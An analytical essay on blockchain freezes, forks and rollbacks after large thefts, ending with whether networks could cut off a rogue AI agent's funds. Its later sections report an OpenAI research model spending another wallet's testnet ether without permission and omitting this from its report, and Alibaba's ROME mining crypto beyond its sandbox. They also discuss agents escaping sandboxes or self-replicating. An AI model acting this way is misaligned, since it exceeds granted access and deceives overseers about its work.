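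Elem and Talmon's finding that narrow measures do at least as well as broad ones rests on these figures:

| | One account or feature | One application or the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the loss contained | 43.5% | 40.4% |
| Median share contained | 25.8% | 10.0% |
| Median time to contain | 90 minutes | 114 minutes |

The medians are far below the averages because a few measures saved nearly everything and most saved little. Elem and Talmon also did not measure harm to bystanders, so breadth is only a stand-in for it.

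The comparison leaves out measures aimed at a single token, such as issuer freezes, which probably contained a larger share than either group. If both tables cover the same 52 cases, the average share contained across all of them was about 46 per cent, higher than either column above, so the missing cases must have raised the average.

Narrow measures can also fail. Sonic froze an attacker's address within two hours of the Balancer theft, which blocked the attacker's own transfers. But many tokens let their owner sign a permission that allows a different address to transfer them. The freeze did not block these permissions, and 78.5 per cent of the money escaped through an address that Sonic had not frozen.

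### Rare, very large thefts

Fewer than 50 of the 601 cases account for about 80 per cent of the total losses. Elem and Talmon describe this with a power law whose exponent is about 1.33. On a common reading, the share of thefts larger than *x* is proportional to *x*^−1.33. Thefts above $100 million would then be about 21 times rarer than thefts above $10 million (10^1.33 is about 21), and thefts above $1 billion would be about 21 times rarer again. Under a bell curve, very large thefts would practically never happen.

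With an exponent this low, one new theft can exceed the combined losses from years of earlier ones. The $6.3 billion taken from Binance in October 2026 equals about two thirds of the combined losses in all 601 cases.

The exact exponent is less reliable than the general pattern. Elem and Talmon cite a p-value below 0.001 as support for the power law, but in the test they used, a small p-value normally means the data do not fit the curve. An exponent of 1.33, read as above, would also mean that it took about 240 of the 601 thefts to reach 80 per cent of the losses, but it took fewer than 50.

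They use the pattern to argue that a network should judge an emergency power mainly by what it would do in a very large theft. Against that benefit they set the distrust that the power creates even when nobody uses it. For a single type of theft, their formula comes to

expected cost = *C* + *p*(*TD* + *B*),

where *C* is the cost of that distrust, *p* the chance of a theft, *T* the time to contain it, *D* the loss per minute and *B* the disruption that the measure causes to everyone else.

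Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a theft that takes $1 million a minute. The expected loss is $3 million if key holders can stop it in 30 minutes, and $7.5 million if a council needs 75 minutes. If both would cause the same disruption, the council is the better choice only if distrust of the key holders would cost the network at least $4.5 million more than distrust of the council.

Nobody knows how to measure that distrust. Elem and Talmon scored 271 online posts with a program that rates the words people use. The average was +0.028 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is close to neutral. They treat this as confirmation that public approval lowers the cost of an emergency power, but they did not test whether approval affected a token's price or how many people used a network. Only three of the posts were about the Gnosis Chain fork. They caution that the costs in the formula are aids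 to thinking and hard to estimate with confidence.

In 471 of the 601 cases nobody used an emergency measure, but the data do not separate people who refused to act from people who could not act or noticed too late. The reasons for refusing therefore have to come from individual cases.

### Bybit, February 2025

On 21 February 2025 thieves stole about 401,000 ether, worth $1.4 billion, from the exchange Bybit by faking the interface it used to approve transfers. Some of the loudest calls to roll Ethereum back came from its critics. U.Today's *Samson Mow Insists on Ethereum Rollback After Bybit's $1.4 Billion ETH Hack* (2025) reported that Mow, who runs a Bitcoin company, wanted a rollback to keep the money out of North Korea's nuclear programme. He and another Bitcoin supporter also posted identical messages claiming to be discussing the options with Vitalik Buterin, which the outlet took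 for trolling, so it is hard to tell how much serious support a rollback had.

Tim Beiko, one of Ethereum's lead developers, rejected the idea. He said the protocol had no fault and that within it there was "nothing to distinguish that transaction from other legitimate transactions" (U.Today, *Beiko*, 2025). He also said The DAO's ether had been stuck for a month, which gave people time to agree on an upgrade, whereas the Bybit thief moved the money at once.

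Beiko's first reason, that Ethereum's protocol had worked correctly, applies to both the Bybit and DAO thefts, so it separates them from Bitcoin's overflow bug but not from each other. His second reason, that the thief could keep moving the funds, does separate Bybit from The DAO. It is the stronger reason because moving the funds can put them beyond the reach of a ledger edit.

The Bybit theft also took a smaller share of all ether, about 0.3 per cent compared with about 5 per cent for the DAO's attacker. The Bybit figure is based on The Block's *Ethereum staking reward burn proposal EIP-8363 pulled from Hegota upgrade* (2026), which describes 60.25 million ether as roughly half of the supply. Binance, MEXC and Bitget lent Bybit a total of about 127,000 ether, a tenth of it in a token that represents staked ether, while the DAO's investors had no comparable lender.

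### Binance, October 2026

The first suspicious transfers left Binance at about 20:05 UTC on 29 October 2026. UA.News' *Where Did Binance's $6.3 Billion Go* (2026) reports that most of the money moved within 20 minutes, across ten networks. About $3.79 billion was on Ethereum and $1.47 billion on Bitcoin. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, and North Korea denied involvement.

As with Bybit, the transactions were valid. Protos explains that on Ethereum the attacker used one wallet's key to sign 50 authorisations, which allowed a program to empty the wallet. For other wallets and networks, the attacker needed only ordinary signed transfers.

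Stablecoin issuers responded first. Tether claims to have frozen more than $1.5 billion of USDT within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). In CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole*, Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, which traces stolen cryptocurrency, says that Tether and Circle, the issuer of USDC, together froze $2.4 billion within an hour.

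Arbitrum's council acted at 00:08 UTC, about four hours after the theft began, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*. It moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, to a holding address. The council had taken three days to act after the Kelp theft. It was much faster this time but still acted after the key holders, which fits Elem and Talmon's finding that key holders act sooner than councils. Both acted too late to stop the transfers out of Binance and could catch only what the thieves had not yet moved or swapped.

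IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* gives TRM's figures, which allow a rough division of the money:

| What happened to it | Amount | Share of $6.36 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers froze it | $2.67 billion | 42% |
| Arbitrum's council or Polygon's block producers stopped it | about $34 million | about 0.5% |
| The thieves held it as ether or bitcoin | about $2.4 billion | 38% |
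| Other tokens, and gaps between estimates | about $1.3 billion | 20% |

The second row is the least certain. TRM puts the total frozen by issuers and Arbitrum at roughly $2.7 billion, which leaves about $30 million for Arbitrum after rounding. The POL stopped on Polygon adds about $4 million. Even if rounding makes the sum look smaller than it is, the networks themselves stopped less than 1.5 per cent of the money.

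The tracing firm Elliptic and Binance give higher estimates of the total frozen, $2.85 billion and $3 billion respectively, but these do not change the conclusion. According to Protos, companies blocked about $2.4 billion of the $3.79 billion taken on Ethereum. Ethereum's validators only had to process the issuers' transactions as usual.

### The ether and bitcoin that nobody froze

By TRM's count, the thieves still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin. Redbord overstated the difficulty in saying that these coins "cannot be frozen". No token issuer can freeze them, but a network can. Arbitrum's council had just taken 8,426 ether, and a majority of Ethereum's validators or Bitcoin's miners could have blocked the thieves' payments, though neither group did.

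Nobody seems to have seriously proposed forking Ethereum or Bitcoin over the theft. CBS News describes the recovery effort in detail and mentions no such proposal. Someone may have suggested a fork on a forum or social media, but the only formal proposal that became widely known was Polygon's, which concerned the stolen POL.

Beiko's argument about moving funds applies less well to this case. CoinGape's *Binance Hacker Launders $136.8M in ETH via THORChain* (2026) reported that the thieves' main ether wallets were inactive for more than two weeks. Everyone could see the addresses, and the sum was larger than Bybit's. But unlike The DAO's attacker, the thieves could move the ether at any time, so validators would have had to freeze the addresses before anyone publicly proposed an edit.

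Binance's customers also had less need of a fork, because the exchange, the world's largest, promised to cover the loss from its own funds. A fork would therefore mostly have repaid Binance itself. Khaleej Times' *Binance sees outflows stabilising as exchange returns online after $6.3 billion heist* (2026) reported that the exchange had replaced 95 per cent of the stolen assets within days.

On 17 November the thieves began to move the ether. They swapped 74,880 ether, worth about $137 million, for bitcoin through THORChain in about three hours. CoinGape put the remainder at 527,521 ether and 18,362 bitcoin. That is more ether than TRM first counted, probably because the thieves had since exchanged other tokens for ether.

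The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026) reported on 6 November that addresses linked to the theft still held about $3.11 billion. By 20 November they held about $2.35 billion, according to UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*. Part of the fall came from lower prices, since ether had dropped from $2,287 on 2 November to about $1,830 on the day of the swaps. At least $247 million had passed through CoinJoin, which combines several people's bitcoin payments in one transaction to hide who paid whom. Elliptic found little evidence that the thieves had turned the money into cash. It also rejected speculation that AI agents were running the laundering, which was clearly automated but showed no sign of an agent making decisions.

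### Getting frozen money back

Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT and that about 1.2 billion of it, roughly a sixth, has gone back to owners or to law enforcement. The total includes the Binance money, which was frozen too recently for any of it to have been returned. To recover frozen money in the United States, the authorities usually need a seizure warrant and then a forfeiture case in which they prove where the money came from.

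On 5 November Binance asked Arbitrum's token holders to return the ether and ARB. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that by 2 December holders had cast 160.6 million ARB in favour, above the required 150 million. Voting was due to close on 4 December, and any transfer would come at least 18 days later.

A court in Abu Dhabi had meanwhile issued an order that named the Arbitrum Foundation among the holders of frozen assets, and the proposal forbids the transfer while any such order prevents it. Binance would have to keep the assets separate and hand them over if a court found that someone else was entitled to them. Coin Insider reports that Binance would also cover, without limit, legal claims against the foundation, the council members and Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum. After the lawsuit over the Kelp money,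 the people who had used the emergency power wanted protection before they released the assets.

### BIP-110

Bitcoin's miners have also declined to adopt a restriction that did not target any particular actor. BIP-110, a 2026 soft fork proposal, would have restricted a class of data included in transactions. Less than 1 per cent of miner signalling was in favour.

Miners who do nothing count as not signalling, so the figure does not show that 99 per cent opposed the restriction. It does show that neutral wording does little for a proposal when the people who must enforce it see no need for it. Miners also earn fees from the transactions that such a rule would exclude. In 2010, by contrast, they accepted a new restriction within hours because the forged coins threatened the value of everything they mined.

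### Comparing the cases

The table covers thefts, forgeries and accidental losses. It leaves out Steem and Juno, where people disputed who should own or vote with coins that nobody had stolen. The third column gives the position before the network acted, because a freeze makes any coins immobile. The table gives each loss as a share of the network's coins or deposits where the figures allow it, and otherwise as an amount.

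| Case | Fault in the chain's own software | Could anyone move the coins? | Who had to agree | Size of the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Most computing power, among a few hundred users | Forged coins about 8,800 times the planned supply | Rollback |
| Ethereum, The DAO, 2016 | No | No, for about a month | Most miners | About 5% of ether | Ledger edit |
| Ethereum, Parity, 2017–18 | No | No | Developers and most miners | About 0.4% of today's ether | Refused |
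| BNB Chain, 2022 | Yes, in its bridge | Yes | Most of 26 active validators | $570 million | Halt and freeze |
| Ethereum, Bybit, 2025 | No | Yes | Validators with most of the stake | About 0.3% of ether | Refused |
| Sui, Cetus, 2025 | No | Yes | Validators with over a third of the stake, to freeze | $223 million | Freeze, then transfer |
| Gnosis Chain, Balancer, 2025 | No | Yes | Most validators | About 7% of deposits | Freeze, then ledger edit |
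| Flow, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Validators and a council | $3.9 million | Halt, then action against 1,060 accounts |
| Arbitrum, Kelp, 2026 | No | Yes | 9 council members | $71 million | Seizure |
| Harmony, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Validators with over two thirds of the stake | Forged coins about 200 times the supply | Rollback |
| Cronos, Tectonic | No | Yes | Few validators, many under one company | Over $75 million | Halt and rollback |
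| Cosmos Hub, Neutron, 2026 | No | Yes | Over a third of the stake to stop, two thirds to restart | About $2.5 million on the Hub | Halt and confiscation |
| Arbitrum, Binance, 2026 | No | Yes | 9 council members | About $30 million | Seizure |
| Polygon, Polymarket and Binance, 2026 | No | Yes | Elected block producers, to freeze | $6.5 million | Freeze, with an edit proposed |
| Ethereum and Bitcoin, Binance, 2026 | No | Yes | Most of the stake or computing power | About 0.5% of ether, under 0.1% of bitcoin | No action |

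Operators acted in all four cases where the chain's own software was at fault. They also acted in eight of the 11 cases without such a fault, so a correctly working protocol protects a thief less than Beiko's answer might suggest.

When nobody can move the coins, even a slow network has time to intervene, but its users may still refuse. Only two cases in the table began this way, both on Ethereum, whose users helped The DAO's investors but refused to help Parity's customers. When the holder can move the coins, the network needs a group that can act first, as Arbitrum's council, Sui's validators and Polygon's block producers could.

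The record therefore best supports the explanation that whether a network acts depends on how many people must agree. Where a small group could freeze or stop coins, it generally did, sometimes over modest sums. But every refusal in the table comes from Ethereum or Bitcoin, which are also the largest of these networks and have the most outspoken defenders of neutrality. Two networks are too few to separate the effect of the number of operators from that of size or culture. Culture must explain some of the difference, since a handful of mining pools assemble most of Bitcoin's blocks and could in principle agree to exclude an address.

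The evidence on whether the size of a loss affects the decision to intervene is mixed. Ethereum's users intervened when 5 per cent of the supply was at stake and refused when it was less than 1 per cent. This is consistent with a threshold, but only one case lies above it. The Cosmos Hub's validators halted their whole chain when about $2.5 million was at stake. Gnosis's co-founder Friederike Ernst has nevertheless said that her team may consider the share of deposits affected before intervening, along with the type of exploit, its novelty and whether the code had been audited. Elem and Talmon have urged GnosisDAO to publish thresholds for such criteria before the next theft.

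Fifteen cases are too few to test four explanations at once, and the sample is biased toward cases where networks acted. Forks and halts make news, but thefts usually do not when nobody asks the network for help. The table omits, for example, earlier victims on Gnosis Chain who received no fork. Networks therefore refuse, or never consider acting, far more often than the table's three out of 15 cases suggest.

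## What a network could take away from an AI agent

An AI agent can have the same things on a blockchain as any other user: money at an address, a contract it controls, a name or some stored data, and a way to pay for computing elsewhere. The AI model that makes the agent's decisions almost always runs on ordinary servers, so a fork can take the agent's money or disable its contracts, but the model keeps running.

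A crypto wallet lets an AI agent pay without asking a person each time, but it doesn't make the agent independent, because whoever runs the servers can still switch them off. People sometimes assume otherwise. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic research group IC3 (the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts), attributes this to two meanings of "autonomy". An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, and execution autonomy if outsiders can't tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither kind of autonomy.

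Suppose an agent has rented a server until Friday and keeps the rest of its money in ether. On Monday, Ethereum's operators install a fork that empties the agent's address. The agent can no longer renew the rental, but it keeps running until Friday unless the server's owner stops it sooner, which the owner could do even without a fork.

### Contracts, names and payments for computing

Freezes and ledger edits work on an agent's money as they do on a thief's, but smart contracts are harder to take away. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, imagine an agent whose owner tells it to increase its holdings, which it does by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

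Suppose the contract sends the agent 10 per cent of each deposit and uses the rest to pay earlier investors. If validators freeze the agent's address, it can't spend its share, but new victims can still pay in. To stop the scheme, the network's operators have to block every transaction that reaches the contract or replace the contract's code. Blocking proved difficult on Ethereum in 2016, because miners often had to run a transaction to find out whether it touched the Dark DAO. Replacing the code takes a hard fork, like the one EIP-999 proposed for Parity's library. Somebody would also have to decide who gets the money left in the contract, most of which came from the victims.

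A name on a blockchain is usually an entry in a contract that links readable text to an address. Allen and colleagues also describe ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum registries where agents can post their identity and build a reputation, so that strangers can find and hire them. A ledger edit could delete such entries, and the agent might lose customers as a result. Anyone with a full copy of the chain could still read what the agent had written there, so the edit could not make that information secret again.

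A rollback could refund an agent for computing it has already used. Suppose the agent pays $1,000 for a week on a server, and at the end of the week the network's operators roll the chain back to before the payment. The agent gets its $1,000 back and the server's owner goes unpaid. A freeze avoids this because it blocks only future payments.

Some markets let people rent out their processors for tokens. The payment network could reject the agent's payments, but the owner of each machine decides whether the program on it keeps running.

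### What IC3 means by an unstoppable agent

Allen and colleagues use "unstoppable autonomous agents" to mean agents that nobody can shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an agent built for an ordinary service might escape its sandbox (a closed test environment) and copy itself. Such agents may have wallets, social media accounts and other tools, but the definition doesn't require them, so a network could take all of an agent's money without stopping it.

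*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) applies the term "self-sovereign agent" to autonomous systems that can acquire, manage and spend resources. A freeze would do more harm to this kind of agent, especially one that has to keep paying for its own servers.

The survey says the abilities an agent would need to become unstoppable are already emerging. It cites research showing that the length of tasks leading agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of acceleration. Other researchers found that existing models could create a separate running copy of themselves on the same machine.

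Copying themselves to outside infrastructure was still "out of reach" for AI models, according to the survey. This conclusion is based on tests by Black and colleagues, in which models managed many of the separate steps, such as setting up cloud servers and writing self-spreading programs, but not the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle.

Those tests used models from early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence of what models could do by late 2026. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* lists Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and several US federal agencies among the recent victims of agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Copying requires more than getting into somebody else's system, since a large model also needs powerful hardware for as long as the copy lasts. But the incidents are a reason not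 to treat the survey's statement as settled.

For agents in general, the survey suggests building limits into contracts. Caps on spending and transaction rates restrict an agent in advance. Circuit breakers automatically suspend its permissions if it spends unusually fast or departs from its declared behaviour, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices swing sharply.

Suppose a company puts $1 million in a contract that lets its agent spend at most $5,000 a day. If the agent goes wrong and the company notices on the third day, it has lost no more than $15,000, and no validator has had to act. But the company must set up the contract beforehand. An ordinary address has no permissions to suspend, because whoever has the private key can spend everything at once. Marino and Juels likewise warn that safeguards will often have to be in place before an agent gets access to a blockchain.

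Circuit breakers therefore don't solve the problem of an agent that already holds its own keys. Detecting and shutting down an unstoppable agent on infrastructure that no single party controls is an open research problem, according to Allen and colleagues.

### Which properties of cryptocurrency create new harms

Marino and Juels trace the dangers of giving agents cryptocurrency to four properties:

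- Sovereignty means that no bank or government stands between users and their money.
- Immutability means that nobody can reverse a payment or change a contract's code.
- Pseudonymity means that addresses are not tied to real identities.
- Trustless transactions are ones in which a contract pays automatically, so the parties need not trust each other.

They argue that these properties lead to three kinds of harm that don't arise when agents use ordinary money. Nobody may be able to stop or undo a harmful agent's transactions. Investigators may be unable to connect the harm to a particular agent. The agent may also find it easier to recruit suppliers and accomplices, because a contract guarantees that they will be paid.

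The claim about sovereignty is too strong. Marino and Juels write that accounts "can never be frozen", but validators on Sui and Gnosis Chain froze addresses, and Arbitrum's council emptied some. Marino and Juels do accept that stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, and they mention an Ethereum rollback among possible objections. They presumably mean the DAO fork, which edited the ledger rather than rolling it back. Their description fits the recent record of Bitcoin and Ethereum much better than that of smaller networks.

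The point about pseudonymity is harder to answer, because someone still has to identify the agent's address before the network can freeze it. An agent that trades tokens all day may look like any other trader. Even if investigators can link several addresses to one owner, the transactions don't show whether that owner is a person or an AI.

A fork could add the most by stopping automatic payments. Suppose an agent puts a reward for some crime into a contract that pays whoever can prove they did it. If a cloud company then switches off the agent's server, the contract can still pay out. The cloud company can't stop that, but the network's operators could empty the contract with a fork.

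### How much money agents control

Marino and Juels cite an estimate that as many as 1 million AI agents already use blockchains. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) found far less evidence of agents acting alone. The study started with more than 1,900 crypto projects labelled as AI, of which 1,035 presented themselves as trading or investment agents, and examined ten closely.

Only three of the ten projects actively traded with pooled funds. Two put money into passive strategies such as staking, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the projects had public addresses, but even for those, the researchers could not verify that software had made the trades without a person signing them. Contributors to ElizaOS, a major agent framework, told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

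The researchers picked the ten by hand, favouring large projects and a variety of strategies, and don't claim the sample represents the whole market. Their data end in late 2025, and models have improved since. The finding is still credible, partly because two of the three authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm with no obvious reason to play down what these projects can do.

The sums were also small. On 30 November 2025, the trading agent Eliza managed about $139,000, and AIXBT, which posts investment advice, managed about $3,400. The best-known rich agent is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that promoted a joke token called GOAT. Marino and Juels report that its GOAT holdings rose to more than $1 million. Yu and colleagues list only $17,485 under its management, although the two figures may not cover the same holdings.

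Giza, which invests automatically for its users, managed more money, about $6.9 million. The money was in individual users' wallets, so the users would bear the loss if a network froze it to punish the software.

### AI systems that used cryptocurrency without permission

The best-documented case comes from OpenAI, which published a report on it in October 2026. On 26 June, during internal training, a research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for crypto trading. The task involved putting contracts on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network that charges fees in ether with no market value. OpenAI had given the model no funded wallet and no permission to spend from any account it might find.

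According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the model wrote a script to derive accounts from public recovery phrases that developers commonly use. A recovery phrase is a list of words from which software can recreate private keys. The script checked 362 addresses, and the model chose one with enough ether to pay the fee.

According to its reasoning log, the model considered whether this was allowed. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes a line from the model about using a publicly known key "ethically?" The model then decided that the ether was effectively abandoned and had no value. In its final answer, it reported the task as complete without mentioning the other account. OpenAI found out on 25 September, 91 days later.

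Nobody lost money, and the model was trying to finish its task, so this is weak evidence that AI systems will steal real funds for their own use. It is better evidence that such behaviour is hard to recognise from outside. The signature was valid, and the account's owner could not tell that a model had made it. OpenAI could find out what happened because it had the model's log. It could also act to prevent a repeat, and says it has added safeguards against live internet access in such cases and a system that alerts its security staff if a model gets online.

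Alibaba's researchers reported a different kind of unauthorised use by ROME, a model they had trained to carry out long tasks with software tools. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that ROME, without being told to, mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for its own training. The researchers called this an "unanticipated" class of unsafe behaviour and said it had gone beyond the intended sandbox. Tyson's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quotes their broader conclusion that current models are "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability".

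A network could in principle have frozen any coins that ROME mined, but it couldn't have returned the researchers' processor time. As with OpenAI, the people who ran the machines were better placed to intervene. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, describes a system that let them monitor each sandbox, stop it and release its resources.

In both cases the AI system was running on its developer's own equipment, so neither was an unstoppable agent in IC3's sense. The evidence is even weaker in some other cases that people have linked to AI. Only the title of the "AI Agent Takeover" vote on Neutron suggested that an AI was involved, and Elliptic found no sign that agents made decisions when the Binance money was laundered.

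### The Internet Computer

The Internet Computer is the hard case because its programs, called canisters, run on the network itself. They can store data, serve web pages and hold tokens. Each canister runs on a group of machines, often 13, that all do the same computation and check that their results match. Running a canister uses up prepaid credits called cycles, and the canister stops when they run out.

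Most canisters have a controller, a person or another program that can change or delete them. A developer can give up control, after which nobody can change the code in the ordinary way. If an AI agent ran entirely in such a canister and earned enough to buy its own cycles, it would have no cloud company or owner that could switch it off.

Holders of ICP, the network's token, could still stop it. They lock up tokens in return for votes, and can vote to remove the code of any canister, even one without a controller, which also erases the program's working data. A proposal takes effect as soon as more than half of all voting power supports it, or after several days if most of the votes cast are in favour. Many holders let their votes follow those of the DFINITY Foundation, which leads the network's development, so a proposal it supports could pass quickly.

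The holders can also halt a whole group of machines, which would stop every canister running there, or they can approve new software for the machines. They routinely vote on software updates, although these don't ordinarily single out one canister.

In 2024, after watching the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton talk on the BBC about AI trying to take over, a user of the Internet Computer asked what could stop a rogue AI on the network. The user described an AI that ran in canisters without a controller, earned money by providing services that seemed useful, and one day turned on people. Another user replied that the governance system could defend against a malicious AI, and that people should therefore keep their voting tokens.

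The reply was right that a vote on the Internet Computer can end a running program, which a fork of Ethereum or Bitcoin can't do to an agent on a rented server. Marino and Juels worry that there may be no way to take down an agent that runs on a decentralised network. On the Internet Computer there is a way, because token holders can vote to end a canister even if it has no controller.

The vote can also affect money on other chains. The Internet Computer's machines can jointly sign Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions for a canister, so a canister can control addresses on those networks. By removing the canister's code, voters could freeze the coins at those addresses without the agreement of Bitcoin's miners or Ethereum's validators. Nobody could then spend the coins unless someone was able to install new code in the same canister.

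The scenario is less realistic for large AI models. Running a model on 13 machines takes at least 13 times as much computing as running it once. Developers have put small models in canisters, but programs that need a large language model usually send their requests to outside servers. Removing the canister would then delete the agent's instructions and cut off its access to money, but the model would keep running for other customers.

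### An agent with $1 million

Suppose a rogue agent runs on a rented server and has $1 million: $500,000 in a dollar stablecoin, $300,000 in ether on Ethereum, and $200,000 in the token of a small proof-of-stake network that needs two-thirds agreement for each block. Investigators know all the agent's addresses.

| Part | Who could block it | What the agent would lose | Precedent against a thief |
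|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 in a stablecoin | The issuer alone | Use of the whole amount | Many freezes by Tether and Circle |
| $300,000 in ether | Validators with more than half of the stake | Use of the whole amount | No address freeze on Ethereum |
| $200,000 in a small network's token | Validators with more than a third of the stake | Use of the whole amount | Gnosis Chain and Sui, among others |

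An AI agent's stablecoins are the easiest thing to block because the issuer can act alone. After the Binance theft, issuers blocked about 42 per cent of the money this way.

The ether is the hardest to take away, because a majority of validators would have to reject other validators' blocks that contain the agent's payments, as well as leave those payments out of their own. Which network the agent keeps its ether on matters more than the amount. If the same $300,000 were on Arbitrum, nine council members could take it in one transaction.

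On the small network, a few companies might together hold a third of the stake, and their software might already include a blacklist. If it doesn't, they could stop the chain while they write one. Intervening could lower the token's price. If all the tokens together are worth $50 million and the price halves, everyone else loses almost $25 million so that the validators can block $200,000. The price might instead stay the same, or rise if people feel safer, but the validators would have to decide before they knew.

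Operators could also edit the ledger to confiscate the ether and the small token, but if the agent had earned the money from willing customers, there would be no victim to repay.

What the agent loses in practice depends on its costs. Suppose its server costs $2,000 a day and it has no income:

| What others block | Money left | Time it can keep paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | 500 days |
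| The stablecoin | $500,000 | 250 days |
| The stablecoin and the small token | $300,000 | 150 days |
| Everything | $0 | None beyond what it has already paid for |

Income makes the agent's savings last longer. If the agent spends $2,000 a day and still earns $1,500 a day that nobody blocks, it draws only $500 a day from its savings, so $300,000 lasts 600 days. If it earns $2,000 a day, it doesn't need savings. A freeze of known addresses takes away what the agent has saved, but it may not affect what customers pay it later.

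In each of these cases, the company renting out the server could cut off the agent's access on the first day, no matter how much was left in the agent's wallets.

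## Would a community act against a known rogue AI agent?

Networks have taken coins from thieves, and Steem's witnesses and Juno's voters took them from owners who had stolen nothing. Most people would find a known rogue AI agent at least as unwelcome, so they might expect a network to act against it too. This argument from precedent needs four premises:

- Identification: operators can tie particular addresses to the agent, on evidence they accept.
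- Time: the agent's assets stay at those addresses until the operators act.
- Motive: the people with the power to act want to use it.
- Coordination: enough operators join in, and no surviving chain or other network serves the agent instead.

The argument fails if any one of these four is false. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). The real chances vary from case to case, and nobody has measured them.

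No public case has tested the argument. Specialists interviewed for The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that the thieves behind the largest theft in cryptocurrency history had used AI.

### What developers and researchers have said

Almost no developers or validators have said publicly whether they would freeze a rogue AI agent or fork to remove its coins. Vitalik Buterin came closest in February 2026, when he replied to a developer known as Sigil, who had described an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself. Buterin objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs", but did not say that Ethereum should block such an agent. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), he also said that Ethereum exists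 to free people, and that more powerful AI would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome hostile to humans.

On the same day, Buterin promoted two planned changes that would make it harder to block such an agent. FOCIL would let a random committee force payments into blocks, and EIP-8141 would let privacy services and accounts controlled by contracts use the same route. Buterin expected the combination to get almost any payment into a block within one or two slots, even if a hostile buyer had bought every slot. He can consistently dislike self-sustaining agents and support both changes, because the changes protect people from censorship and the network has no way to distinguish people from agents. But his dislike of such agents is therefore poor evidence that he would support a freeze.

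Researchers have mostly asked for safeguards that work without a fork. Marino and Juels want kill switches in the contracts that agents create, and reversible transactions. Allen and colleagues leave open who could shut down an unstoppable agent.

An ordinary user also raised the issue in *How can we make AGI in blockchain really safe?*, a thread on a forum about open AI development, by asking how people could stop a hostile AI on a decentralised network. The user feared that economic interests would make a running blockchain very hard to stop. The person who replied recommended their own unfinished cryptography project and did not answer the question.

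### Identification

Investigators are good at linking addresses to each other. UA.News reports that ZachXBT traced money from the Bitget and Binance thefts to a single address, which suggests that the same group carried out both. Days after the Binance theft, ZachXBT reported a theft of more than $106 million from an unnamed European organisation and was highly confident that North Korea's Lazarus Group was not responsible. According to The Paypers' *EU entity may have lost USD 106 million, says ZachXBT* (2026), ZachXBT based this judgement on how the thief laundered the money, and nobody had independently confirmed the loss.

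A thief's address is suspect because stolen coins went there, which anyone can check on the chain. If an agent has stolen nothing, its address is suspect only because of who holds the key, which the chain does not record.

Marino and Juels suggest that monitoring tools could look for "signatures" of agents in transaction data, but a person's trading program may leave the same signatures.

The developer's records are better evidence, as they were when an OpenAI model spent someone else's test ether. But the key it used came from a public recovery phrase, so anyone could have used it. Such records can show that an AI has a key without ruling out that a person has it too.

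A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read, could help with that. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explains that an agent can generate its key there and keep it from everyone, including the person who launched it. The processor can also sign a statement that identifies the program it is running. If outsiders can read that program and see that it never reveals the key, they have good reason to think no person holds it.

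Allen and colleagues point out the limits of such a statement. It proves a certain program is running, but outsiders who haven't seen the code learn little about what it does. A person might also keep the right to send the program instructions or updates. An agent trying to hide would not publish the statement, so the best evidence will tend to exist for agents whose makers want people to know about them.

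Even if an agent has a cryptographic identity and looks independent to everyone who deals with it on the chain, it may still have an owner. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes such an identity for an agent on Solana and acknowledges that an operator who holds the key can act as the agent. In the deployment it describes, the operator can also stop the agent by switching off the program that produces its proofs.

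To call an agent rogue, operators would have to believe that nobody entitled to direct it still can. That is hard to prove because it means proving a negative. According to MPost's *TRM Labs Report* (2026), investigators instead try to find the people who controlled an AI system, understood the risk and took the profit. If they find nobody, the agent may have no controller, or its owner may have hidden well. A thief would also have good reason to claim that an AI had acted alone.

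The most persuasive evidence would probably be an admission from the company that had lost control of the agent, with logs of the agent creating the key. The company would expose itself to lawsuits by admitting this, so people would have less reason to suspect it of inventing the story.

### Time

The best support for this premise is that stolen coins sometimes remain unmoved, as The DAO's ether did for about a month and the Binance thieves' ether for more than two weeks.

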